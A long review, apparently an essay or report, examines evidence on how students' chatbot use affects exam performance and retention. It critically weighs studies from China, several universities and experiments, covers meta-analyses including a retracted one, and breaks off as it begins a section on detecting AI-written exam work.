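
The design is "staggered" because students started using AI in different months. The researchers compared each month's starters separately with students who never used AI, then averaged the results. Simpler versions of the method also compare later starters with earlier ones, which makes the later starters look better than they should if the earlier starters' marks are still falling.

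### Who lost marks?

The researchers couldn't see what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred it from how long the homework took. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. More than half of the AI users took 20 to 50 minutes, and these students got very high homework marks but did very badly in the exams.

Strömberg and colleagues classify anything under 50 minutes as homework outsourcing, meaning having a chatbot produce the answers, and anything under 45 minutes as full outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% were under 50 minutes and 50% were under 45.

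Students who do well on homework normally also do well in exams. But among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks tended to have lower exam marks.

AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment had about the same exam marks as non-users who spent that long, and better homework marks. Their exam marks before they started using AI had been close to average, so they weren't unusually strong students to begin with.

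People disagree about what this group's results show. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay from August 2026, says The Economist took them as a sign that AI can help students who use it intelligently. The essay objects that AI does its damage by saving students time, so comparing students who spent equal time leaves the damage out. That is a good objection if you want to know what AI did to students in this county. Equal time is the right comparison for judging whether AI harms a student who keeps working, although the students chose for themselves how long to work. In either case, the slower users' exam marks were similar to non-users', not better.

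About a fifth of the students who had used AI for more than five months still spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment, but Strömberg told the essay's writer that only four of them spent more than 65 minutes.

The essay also exaggerates the overall figures. It puts the share of all students who fully outsourced their homework at 50%, but that figure applies only to established AI users. About 80% of students used AI, so the share of all students can't have been much above 40%. It also presents the entrance-exam losses of 18% and 24% as the overall fall, when they apply to students who had used AI for at least two years. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the county's average mark in the monthly exams by 9.9%.

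Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, compared with 30% for those who reported five hours or more. This is consistent with AI causing the losses, though students who are falling behind might also turn to chatbots more often. The best third of students lost 24% and the weakest third 16%, so using AI for coursework narrowed the gap between them. Using a chatbot during an exam probably narrows the gap too, but by helping weak students most.

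### How far can the Chinese estimates be trusted?

The method works only if the AI users' marks would have changed in the same way as the non-users' marks had they not used AI, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, but the researchers could check the ten months before students started using AI. The two groups' averages were almost identical over that period, with the future users ahead by about 0.2%.

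Students who don't use chatbots when four fifths of their classmates do may be unusual in ways that school records don't show. However, the result barely changed when the researchers added students who had not yet started using chatbots to the comparison group. Teachers might also have written easier exams as their classes got weaker, which would hide part of the fall in scores. On county-wide exams, which were the same for every school, the estimated fall was about 23%.

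Gabriel Demombynes raises a different objection in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. Some event in a student's life might both lower their marks and push them towards AI. In parts of China, for example, many children's marks drop sharply after their parents leave to find work elsewhere. Those children might well start asking a chatbot for help with homework.

Strömberg and colleagues argue, fairly convincingly, that if such events were common and severe, some students who didn't use AI should have suffered similar falls, particularly in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. But only five non-users in the whole sample had their average drop by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that family upheaval can't explain most of the effect, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

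The adoption dates are a bigger worry because students reported them from memory in June 2025. Teachers had told them to look up when they registered for their AI apps, but nobody checked whether they did. Students' marks did not start falling before the recorded dates, as they would have if the students had given dates that were too late.

But some of the earliest dates are hard to believe. The researchers' estimates include students who said they first used generative AI in September 2022, and another group who started that October. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Doubao in August 2023. Other text generators existed, but it is hard to see which of them could have done several subjects' homework for teenagers in central China that autumn. Perhaps these students misremembered, or counted some other homework app. If so, something other than generative AI would have to explain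 why the October group's exam marks fell by roughly a quarter within months.

The doubtful dates matter for two of the study's findings. One is that the penalty, measured five months after a student first used AI, shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers may be adapting. But the 25% figure depends on the students whose dates are doubtful. The 16% figure is more reliable, because far more students had started using AI by then and the chatbots they named certainly existed.

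The researchers also found that entrance-exam losses take two years to appear in full. They compared students who took the June 2025 exams and had started using AI at different times, rather than following the same students through several entrance exams. Everyone in the "two years or more" group had therefore started by June 2023, when few students used AI. A slow decline is plausible, since entrance exams cover several years of material and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it beforehand. But the early starters may also have differed from the later ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't check earlier trends for these exams as they did for the monthly ones. Averaged over all AI users, including recent starters, the loss on both entrance exams was about 7%.

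A fall of 1.4 SD would take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 8%. Demombynes compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which is less than a quarter as large. But the 1.4 SD comes from marks averaged over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less between students than marks in one subject do, because a student who is poor at English may be good at chemistry, so the same fall in marks amounts to more standard deviations. The loss in mathematics alone was 0.84 SD, which is a fairer figure to compare with most other studies. That is still very large, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom fifth.

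The fall in marks is harder to explain because the students saved so little study time. They spent roughly 42 to 44 hours a week on lessons and homework, and using AI saved them between 2.2 and 2.8 of those hours. Their study time fell by about 6%, while their marks fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students learn more per hour from practice questions than from most other study, that those who skip them also get less out of later lessons, and that the same students probably used AI for weekday work that the platform didn't record. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure them.

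The monthly exam results are convincing evidence that outsourcing homework hurt these students. The size of the loss is less certain, and the two-year entrance-exam figures are the weakest of the main estimates.

### Flagged homework at Purdue

The Purdue programming course, where students with more suspicious homework tended to do worse in supervised exams, allows a closer look at individual assignments. Racovan and colleagues built their scoring tool, Argus, around the way students there hand in code. Students write C programs on a university server, which saves a copy each time they test their work. Argus can therefore examine how a program developed as well as its final version.

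Argus bases part of its score on style. It counts features that the course hasn't taught and the assignment doesn't need, and odd comments, such as those that name an AI model. It gives less weight to a feature that many students in the class used, since the assignment may have called for it.

The rest of the score depends on timing. It goes up if a student finishes unusually fast for the length of the assignment, or if at least 30 new lines appear at 15 or more a minute, which looks more like pasting than typing.

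In spring 2026, three staff members reviewed the 300 students with the highest scores, plus anyone in the top 150 for a single assignment. They judged the cases independently and then agreed on a verdict. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm.

The flagged students averaged 61.9% across the three written exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, those with five averaged 59.0%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

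These figures can't show that chatbots caused the difference, since students who found C difficult may have used them more. Racovan and colleagues didn't adjust for earlier grades, so they can't separate this from any harm the chatbots did. They also cite research from 2017, before ChatGPT, which found that students who plagiarised had lower final grades.

One comparison suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because weaker students are more likely to use AI. Across all six years, students with very low Argus scores averaged 73.6% in exams. Most of them must have come from the earlier years, when almost everyone's score was low, so this is roughly the average of a whole class before chatbots became common. If the only change by 2026 was that weaker students had moved into the flagged group, the unflagged students should have averaged clearly more than that, but they averaged 73.5%. However,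 the exams changed from year to year, and the unflagged group probably includes some AI users because the reviewers gave students every benefit of the doubt. Settling the question would require each student's earlier grades.

### A gap that narrowed during the term

At the University of British Columbia, the difference between chatbot users and non-users was clearest in the first exam. Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati (2026), in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, studied 68 students on a course about reading and criticising research papers. Students could use chatbots for weekly take-home assignments if they reported how they used them, and then did the same kind of task without help in three midterms.

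| Exam | Reported using a chatbot | Reported no use | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm 1 | 71.2 | 79.6 | 0.016 |
| Midterm 2 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 0.133 |
| Midterm 3 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 0.499 |

Park and colleagues think that students adjusted their chatbot use after seeing how it affected their exam marks. The lighter users did rely on chatbots less after the second midterm. But the gap might also have narrowed because everyone got used to the format, and part of the change could be chance, since each comparison included only 21 to 23 users.

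Only 23 of the 68 students reported using a chatbot. The researchers doubt that many hid their use, because it carried no penalty. But in Potasznik and Haehn's Boston study, some students wouldn't fill in an honest AI log even when a professor required one. If a few of the students who reported no use did use a chatbot, the comparison between users and non-users is less reliable.

Results can depend heavily on how students use chatbots, as two of the heavy users show. After the first midterm, one began having a chatbot summarise the papers for almost every assignment, and their marks went from 65% to 48% to 38%. Another used chatbots on most assignments to improve drafts, check ideas and explain concepts, but never to write an answer from scratch, and went from 69% to 72% to 79%. Two students are too few to generalise from, and the first may have been struggling for other reasons. But a student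 who has read only summaries all term will obviously have trouble when they're given a whole paper in an exam.

Feedback from exams can't be enough by itself, because the Chinese students also had regular exams, which often resembled their homework, and established AI users still lost marks. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that a decline spread over six months is hard to trace to its cause. The Canadian assignments also counted only for completion, so a student had less to gain by handing in a chatbot's polished answer.

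### When researchers choose the chatbot

Experiments can avoid the problem that weaker students may use chatbots more. In the best-known one, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 Turkish high school students. They gave some classes a plain chatbot that would supply answers during mathematics practice, and others a version meant to help without giving away the solution. The students then took a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session.

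According to Strömberg and colleagues' summary of the results, the plain chatbot greatly improved students' practice marks but lowered their exam marks by 17%. Its users didn't think they had learned any less. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which re-creates the experiment with simulated data, reports that the guarded chatbot made no significant difference to unaided marks. So the guardrails seem to have prevented most of the harm, without making students better at mathematics on their own.

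Strömberg and colleagues consider this 17% similar to their own 20% and take it as support, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a percentage of the average mark depends on how hard the exam is. A 17% loss is about five marks if the average is 30 out of 100, and nearly 14 if it is 80. The timing also differed. In China, the losses were small in the first month and took about half a year to build up, perhaps because students had to work out how to get their homework done with a general chatbot. The Turkish system already had the questions loaded.

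A tutor designed for teaching can improve learning, not just avoid harming it. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. But the study compared the tutor with a class, not with doing homework alone, and the students were highly motivated. It also didn't measure how many of them would have chosen the tutor over ChatGPT when studying on their own. In China, most students used general chatbots even though free tutoring tools existed.

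Ordinary chatbots don't always reduce learning either. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it in supervised sessions, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. *The 50 Percent Problem* dismisses this experiment as nothing like the way most students use AI. That difference may explain the result. Students who have to stay until the session ends gain little by finishing early, whereas at home the time saved is the main attraction of using AI.

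In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) ran two randomised experiments with about 300 econometrics students in Chile, who all had access to a chatbot built from their course materials. Before the midterm, a third of them got three emails encouraging them to use it, which had no detectable effect on marks. Before the final, about half got emails on how to use it as a tutor, with prompts for generating practice questions and a reminder to check its answers. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final, and the gain came from open-response questions, not multiple choice.

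The first result is weaker than it sounds because the encouragement raised use by only 11 percentage points. Even if the chatbot had improved each extra user's mark by 0.3 SD, the group's average would have risen by just 0.03 SD, far too little to detect with 303 students.

The second result, a gain of 0.21 SD, may be overstated. Guidance raised the share of students who used the chatbot like a tutor by 10 percentage points. If the whole gain came from these additional students, they improved by about 2 SD on average, which is hard to believe. The emails may also have helped students whose use changed in ways the survey didn't capture, or reminded students to practise. The emails cost little to send, though, and other courses could easily test them.

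### Two economics classes in Massachusetts

The experiment closest to an ordinary course with an AI ban took place at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two sections of an economics course that Rojas taught on the same days. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use AI and got advice on how to use it well. The 28 in the morning section were not allowed to use it and got advice on other ways to study. Both sections took the same two midterms on paper, without notes or devices.

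UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports no significant difference in exam marks between the two classes. Rojas says AI helped students learn "more efficiently and confidently", since those in the AI section reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation.

In a separate post, *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, Rojas points out that the AI section scored higher on nearly everything and suggests that a bigger study might have found a real benefit. The regressions don't support this for exams. The AI section was 5.3 points ahead on the first midterm, but only 1.6 after adjustment for earlier grades and other differences between the students. On the second midterm, the same adjustment turned a 1.4-point lead into a 2.0-point deficit. One likely reason is that half of the morning section were transfer students, compared with about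 a quarter of the afternoon section, and transfer students did worse on the second midterm.

The study was small, but it could have detected a very large loss. Allowing for chance, the adjusted result for the second midterm is compatible with anything from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about three. A 20% fall like the one in China would have lowered the AI section's scores by about 17 points.

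But Rojas writes that students in both sections, including the morning one where AI was banned, used AI or other outside help for their take-home essays. The experiment therefore compared permission and advice with a ban that nobody could enforce. It suggests that openly allowing AI, with some guidance, did no great harm to exam marks in a course where students were already using it. To measure how using AI for the essays affected exam marks, the researchers would have needed a group that didn't use it.

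## How much knowledge and skill remains after the chatbot is taken away?

Students who learn with a chatbot's help can remember as much as other students, or slightly more, if they still do most of the thinking. If the chatbot does it for them, they probably remember less. But few researchers have tested students again after a delay, and two of the main trials had opposite results. Students who had been allowed AI scored about 4 percentage points higher than the others after a week in one trial, but 11 points lower after 45 days in the other.

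In nearly all of this research, people used AI while studying, practising or writing, not during an exam, and then took a test without it.

### Retrieval practice and cognitive offloading

Retrieval practice means recalling material from memory, which makes it easier to recall again later. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read two short passages. The students then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, without finding out what they had missed. They took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or a week.

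| Delay before the final test | Recalled after rereading | Recalled after retrieval practice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading led to slightly better results on a test five minutes later but clearly worse results on later tests. In a second experiment, students who only reread a passage were the most confident that they would remember it but remembered the least a week later.

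Cognitive offloading means passing mental work to a tool, such as saving a phone number instead of memorising it. Barcaui argues in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) that a chatbot is a more extreme case than a notebook or a calculator, because it can take over understanding and combining ideas as well as storing them. Offloading does harm when the tool takes over the part that the student is supposed to be learning. A physics student who uses a calculator gets less practice at long division, but the course isn't meant to teach that.

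Suppose a homework question asks why bond prices fall when interest rates rise. A student working alone has to remember what a bond pays, then work out what a buyer would give for it. If the student pastes the question into a chatbot, they can read a clear explanation, which is closer to rereading than to remembering. They may also come away feeling that they knew the answer all along.

### What happens if the chatbot is there in the exam?

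An exam is retrieval practice too, so a student who uses a chatbot in one may lose a chance to strengthen what they know. The loss should depend on when they ask. A student who pastes in every question recalls almost nothing, while one who tries each question first and asks only when stuck still does most of the recalling, and might learn something from the reply to a question they would otherwise have left blank.

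This is an inference from memory research. The trials below can't confirm it, because their participants weren't using AI to answer exam questions.

The Corvinus experiment comes closer, because one group had taken its midterms with chatbots before everyone sat the short test without AI. That group did slightly better on the short test, the opposite of what we would expect from retrieval practice, but the rules changed late, so the result is weak evidence either way.

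In a course with two or three exams a year, students also get far more retrieval practice from homework than from exams, so losing the homework practice would probably matter more.

### A week after learning with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. Roughly half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open. The others could use ordinary web pages, including Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help.

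About a week later, 205 of the students came back for ten more questions and a new essay on the same topic, again without help. They hadn't known there would be another test.

In the July 2026 version of the published results, about three quarters of the advantage from AI remained after a week. In the October revision, about half remained.

| Test | Average without AI (October) | Advantage with AI, July version | Advantage with AI, October version |
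|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after learning | 56.3% | 6.7 points (*p* = 0.034) | 7.2 points (*p* = 0.021) |
| A week later | 50.0% | 5.1 points (*p* = 0.027) | 3.9 points (*p* = 0.068) |

An advantage of 3.9 points on a ten-question test is about two fifths of a question. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI also wrote somewhat better essays, by 0.24 SD (*p* = 0.083). Neither result is strong evidence of a lasting benefit, but a large loss looks unlikely in this setting.

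The immediate gain is also less reliable because more students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, according to both the supervisors and the students themselves. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they excluded students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody appears to have broken the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain a week later is more trustworthy.

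Both groups spent about 33 minutes learning. The group with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching, but only about a minute and a half more reading. If the gain is real, the chatbot's explanations probably helped more than the extra reading time.

### Did it matter how students used ChatGPT?

A research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted the users by what they had asked it to do. Of these users, 61% had it work with them, mostly by explaining things; 9% had it do the work for them; and 27% did both.

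| Use of ChatGPT | Essay, with AI | Essay, a week later | Test, straight after | Test, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the student | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Did the work | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |
| Both | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |

The figures are differences from the group without AI, in standard deviations. Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later.

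This fits the idea of cognitive offloading well, but 9% of the users is only six or seven people, and their test result a week later could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.54). In the July version, a language model sorted the students and put far more of them in this category. That larger group still had a test advantage of 0.19 SD after a week, although this could have been chance too. Both versions show the loss of the essay advantage, but only the newer one shows test scores falling below the comparison group's.

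Students who asked ChatGPT for explanations and also had it write some of their text did at least as well on both tests as those who mostly asked for explanations. This complicates the case for a simple rule against letting AI write. Perhaps a student who has understood the topic loses little by getting help with a paragraph. But the students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the groups may have differed from the start.

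### The "cognitive crutch" trial

Barcaui got the opposite overall result with business students at a large Brazilian university. In late 2024, Barcaui gave 120 of them two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation about AI, and randomly assigned them to use either ChatGPT or only traditional sources such as textbooks, library databases and web searches. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a supervised surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

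The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD (*p* = 0.002). Similar numbers dropped out of each group, so dropouts don't obviously explain the gap.

The trial can't confirm Barcaui's conclusion that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, because nobody tested the students right after they had prepared their presentations. The article's forgetting curves start both groups at 100%, but the ChatGPT group might have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

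The ChatGPT group does seem to have studied less, reporting 3.2 hours of work compared with 5.8 in the other group. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in scores fell from 1.1 to 0.65 points out of ten, and Barcaui treats the remaining gap as harm from ChatGPT beyond the effect of studying less. But the adjustment compares the groups at about 4.5 hours, which is more than one standard deviation above the ChatGPT group's average and more than one below the other group's. Few students in either group can have studied for close to that amount of time. The article's test statistic for study time is also less than half of what its averages and standard deviations imply, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

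It also isn't clear how much of the test covered what each student had studied. The article describes everyone as studying the same topics, but it also reports that each student got one topic at random and that the test drew evenly on all of them. If students prepared only their own topic, most of the questions were about other people's presentations. ChatGPT could still have made a difference, but it is harder to see why the difference would be so large.

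Barcaui also didn't check whether the comparison group avoided chatbots. If some of them secretly used one and it harmed their learning, the true effect would be larger than the one measured.

As with the Chinese schools, the full 11-point gap still matters, because the time saved is part of ChatGPT's effect. But the gap doesn't show that students learn less from an hour of study with ChatGPT than from an hour without it.

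### Programmers, puzzles and essays

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz without it (*p* = 0.010). Less time on the task can't easily explain the lower scores, because the developers with AI didn't finish significantly faster.

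The difference was 0.74 SD, but with 52 people the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The quiz came soon after the task, so it measured how much the developers had learned rather than how much they later forgot.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the developers' screens. Fan's (2026) review of this research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that developers who stayed mentally engaged while using AI kept up their learning, and those who delegated the work did not. Fan points out that the developers chose how to work, so the more capable or motivated ones may have chosen the better method.

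The same review describes trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants. AI help improved their work while they had it but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. This decline occurred mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern with logic puzzles. Once the AI was removed, people who had asked it for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may already have been slower. The more reliable finding is that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own.

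The most famous study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is one of the least informative about retention. Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 54 people write short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't quote accurately from it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

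Unsurprisingly, people can't quote sentences they didn't write, and their failure to do so is weak evidence about whether they understood the topic. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing, but that could just mean they were doing less work at the time. It isn't evidence of lasting damage. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it. In a published comment, Stanković and colleagues (2025) criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results, and recommended interpreting some of the findings more cautiously.

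### Never learning a skill and losing one

Most of these studies are about people failing to learn something new. Even Shen and Tamkin's experienced developers were new to that library. Losing a skill you already have is a different problem, and the best-known evidence for it comes from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

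Contractor and Reyes describe this as consistent with "deskilling", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The study was a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 patients, not a randomised trial. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors' workload may have changed.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the finding wouldn't apply directly to students. These doctors had each done thousands of colonoscopies, so they had a well-practised skill to lose, unlike a first-year chemistry student who has never balanced an equation. Spotting a growth on a moving image also takes constant attention, and a doctor who gets used to on-screen markers may stop looking as hard. Solving an equation is a different kind of task, and a chatbot gives more than markers because it writes out the whole solution.

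An expert who is out of practice may recover quickly, because people usually relearn things faster than they learned them the first time. But a student who never learned the material has to start from the beginning, possibly in a later course that assumes they know it.

In a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues, cited by Contractor and Reyes, using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This may be because the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts.

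To find out whether students lose skills, researchers would need to test something the students can already do, such as integrating by hand, and then test it again after months of chatbot use. The trials above mostly used new material.

### Why do the findings differ?

| Study | People tested | How long they worked | Unaided test | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | 205 undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | A week later | 3.9 points higher |
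| Barcaui | 85 undergraduates | As long as they liked over two weeks | About 45 days later | 11 points lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | One learning task | Soon after | 17% lower |

How much people retain probably depends partly on how they use the chatbot. The best evidence comes from experiments that give everyone the same AI and randomly steer some of them towards doing their own thinking. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering raised later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Those four include the Turkish school experiment, whose chatbot avoided giving away solutions, and Gallegos's experiment with emails to students in Chile.

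Hou and colleagues (2026), who studied 95 engineering students, found the largest gain. Students who followed a structured series of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than students without AI, while those who used AI however they liked scored only 0.09 SD higher.

The other two experiments found no benefit. Bassner and colleagues (2026) tried a tutor designed to support programming students without solving everything for them, and its users learned no more than those with ordinary ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues (2026) gave students written guidance that made them paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't improve. A tool's design influences how students use it but doesn't determine it, since a student can accept a hint without thinking or check a full solution line by line for mistakes.

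The results also depend on what the comparison group did. Barcaui's comparison group studied for almost twice as long as the ChatGPT group, while everyone in the Middlebury experiment had 35 minutes. Some experiments compare AI with a good alternative, such as the active-learning class Kestin and colleagues used. An AI tutor might compare well with studying a textbook alone but badly with taking careful notes.

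Incentives may explain why students outsource work at home that they would do themselves in a laboratory. Contractor and Reyes describe this with a simple model, in which a student puts effort into research (reading and searching) and writing. Both produce knowledge, and knowledge also improves the essay. Leaving out a constant for how hard the student finds effort, the knowledge gained without AI is

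*K* = *v*(*r*² + *w*²) + *q*[*w* + *s*(*r*² + *w*²)]

Here *v* is how much the student values knowledge and *q* is how much they value a good essay. The student learns *r* per unit of effort spent on research and *w* per unit spent on writing, and *s* is how much their knowledge improves the essay.

The second main term is the knowledge that the student gains only because the essay counts. It disappears if AI writes the essay, while *r* goes up if AI acts as a tutor.

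To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that *r*, *w* and *q* are 1, *s* is 0.5, and a tutor raises *r* to 1.2.

| Student | No AI | AI as tutor only | AI as tutor, and it writes the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on the subject (*v* = 1) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Mostly wants the mark (*v* = 0.2) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The keen student loses about 40% of their learning by handing over the essay, and the other student loses about 80%. Before chatbots, a student with little interest in carbon capture still had to learn something about it to get a decent mark. In the model, students are also more likely to hand over the essay when AI writes a better one than they could. The Middlebury students had GPT-4o, and the chatbots of late 2026 are much more capable, so the temptation is probably stronger now. (The model assumes that students learn nothing from reading the AI's essay, which is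 too pessimistic for at least some of them.)

Students may also expect too much from AI. The Middlebury students who weren't allowed to use it guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the estimated effect. Those who were allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the estimate.

Finally, short experiments can miss effects that build up slowly. The exam losses in the Chinese schools took about half a year to develop, so a 35-minute session could not have shown them. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), whose work Fan summarises, examined a longer record of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do. Their scores on supervised retention tests fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. This is another before-and-after comparison,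 so other changes could have contributed, but the rise in unsupervised scores makes a general decline in ability a less likely explanation.

### What do the meta-analyses show?

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. The most favourable one on ChatGPT, published by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan in May 2025, is no longer usable. Wang and Fan combined 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance (0.867 on a scale similar to standard deviations). They recommended using it widely at various levels of education.

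*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* found numerous mistakes in the numbers that the analysis had taken from the original studies, and urged the journal's editors to consider retracting the analysis. The publisher retracted it in April 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). GovTech quotes the journal's explanation that the discrepancies "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity of the analysis". By then many people had cited the article as evidence that chatbots work in education, so people may keep repeating the figure.

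Fan describes two other meta-analyses. Deng and colleagues (2025) found an average gain of 0.7 in performance, but better performance with ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that students learned more. Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) estimated an effect of 0.42 for mathematics education and found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. Small samples make this bias worse, because a small study has to find a large effect for its result to be statistically significant. In a separate review, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that only 21% of 56 studies were large enough to meet minimum standards for detecting an effect.

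Contractor and Reyes were stricter about which studies they included. In their July version, they accepted only randomised experiments with at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI and a test that students took unaided. In the October version, they combined 14 studies by other researchers and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That is less than a quarter of the retracted figure, but would still be a respectable result for an educational programme.

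Results varied widely between the studies. The plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment lowered scores by 0.19 SD, while the guided prompts in Hou and colleagues' experiment raised them by 0.86 SD. Many of the other systems were tutors built for a particular course or lessons led by a teacher, so the average isn't a good prediction of the effect on a student using ChatGPT alone.

It also provides little evidence about retention. Of the 13 studies listed in July, only one had a separate retention test in the comparison. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), who ran that study, taught programming to 69 children aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. The children with AI did much better than the others during training, about the same straight afterwards, and 0.41 SD better on one task a week later, although that last difference was only marginally significant.

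The July list also left out Barcaui's trial, which appears to meet all the criteria. Including it with the weight of an average study would have lowered the July average from 0.18 SD to about 0.12 SD.

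## Can examiners tell when a chatbot was used?

Examiners often miss chatbot answers, and when they suspect one they can seldom prove it from the script alone. The best text detectors now make few mistakes on writing that is entirely human or entirely AI, but they can't reliably distinguish an essay written by a chatbot from a student's own essay with the English polished by one.

Two of the cases below come from real exams, both unsupervised. Most tests of detectors used essays, articles or abstracts instead.

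### What human markers notice

For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading in England in summer 2023. They set up 33 fake student accounts, gave the chatbot each question with a standard instruction and handed in its replies unedited. Some exams required four short answers in two and a half hours, and others a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. Students could use books and the internet, but not AI. The markers also had 1,134 real scripts to grade and were not told about the study.

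Examiners flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%) and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. None of the 17 AI essays raised concern. On average, the AI scripts scored about five marks, or half a degree class, higher than the students' scripts. They scored lower only in a final-year module, which had just three AI scripts.

The markers had no detection software and only general advice about misconduct, such as to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true. The detection figures cover only the 63 AI scripts, all of which a marker could have caught by flagging everybody. They don't show how often the same markers suspected honest students.

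*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) measured both kinds of error in an experiment. Five admissions officers at an American master's programme judged 100 essays, half of which a detector had classified as AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

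The published percentages imply that the officers suspected roughly 70% of the AI essays and a third of the human ones. If only one essay in five were AI-written, about two thirds of the essays they suspected would be human-written.

Familiarity with chatbot writing may help examiners recognise AI-written work more than subject knowledge does. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Deans and colleagues in which even subject experts did barely better than chance at recognising AI-written graduate coursework. By contrast, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these frequent users detect AI text accurately.

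### What AI text detectors measure

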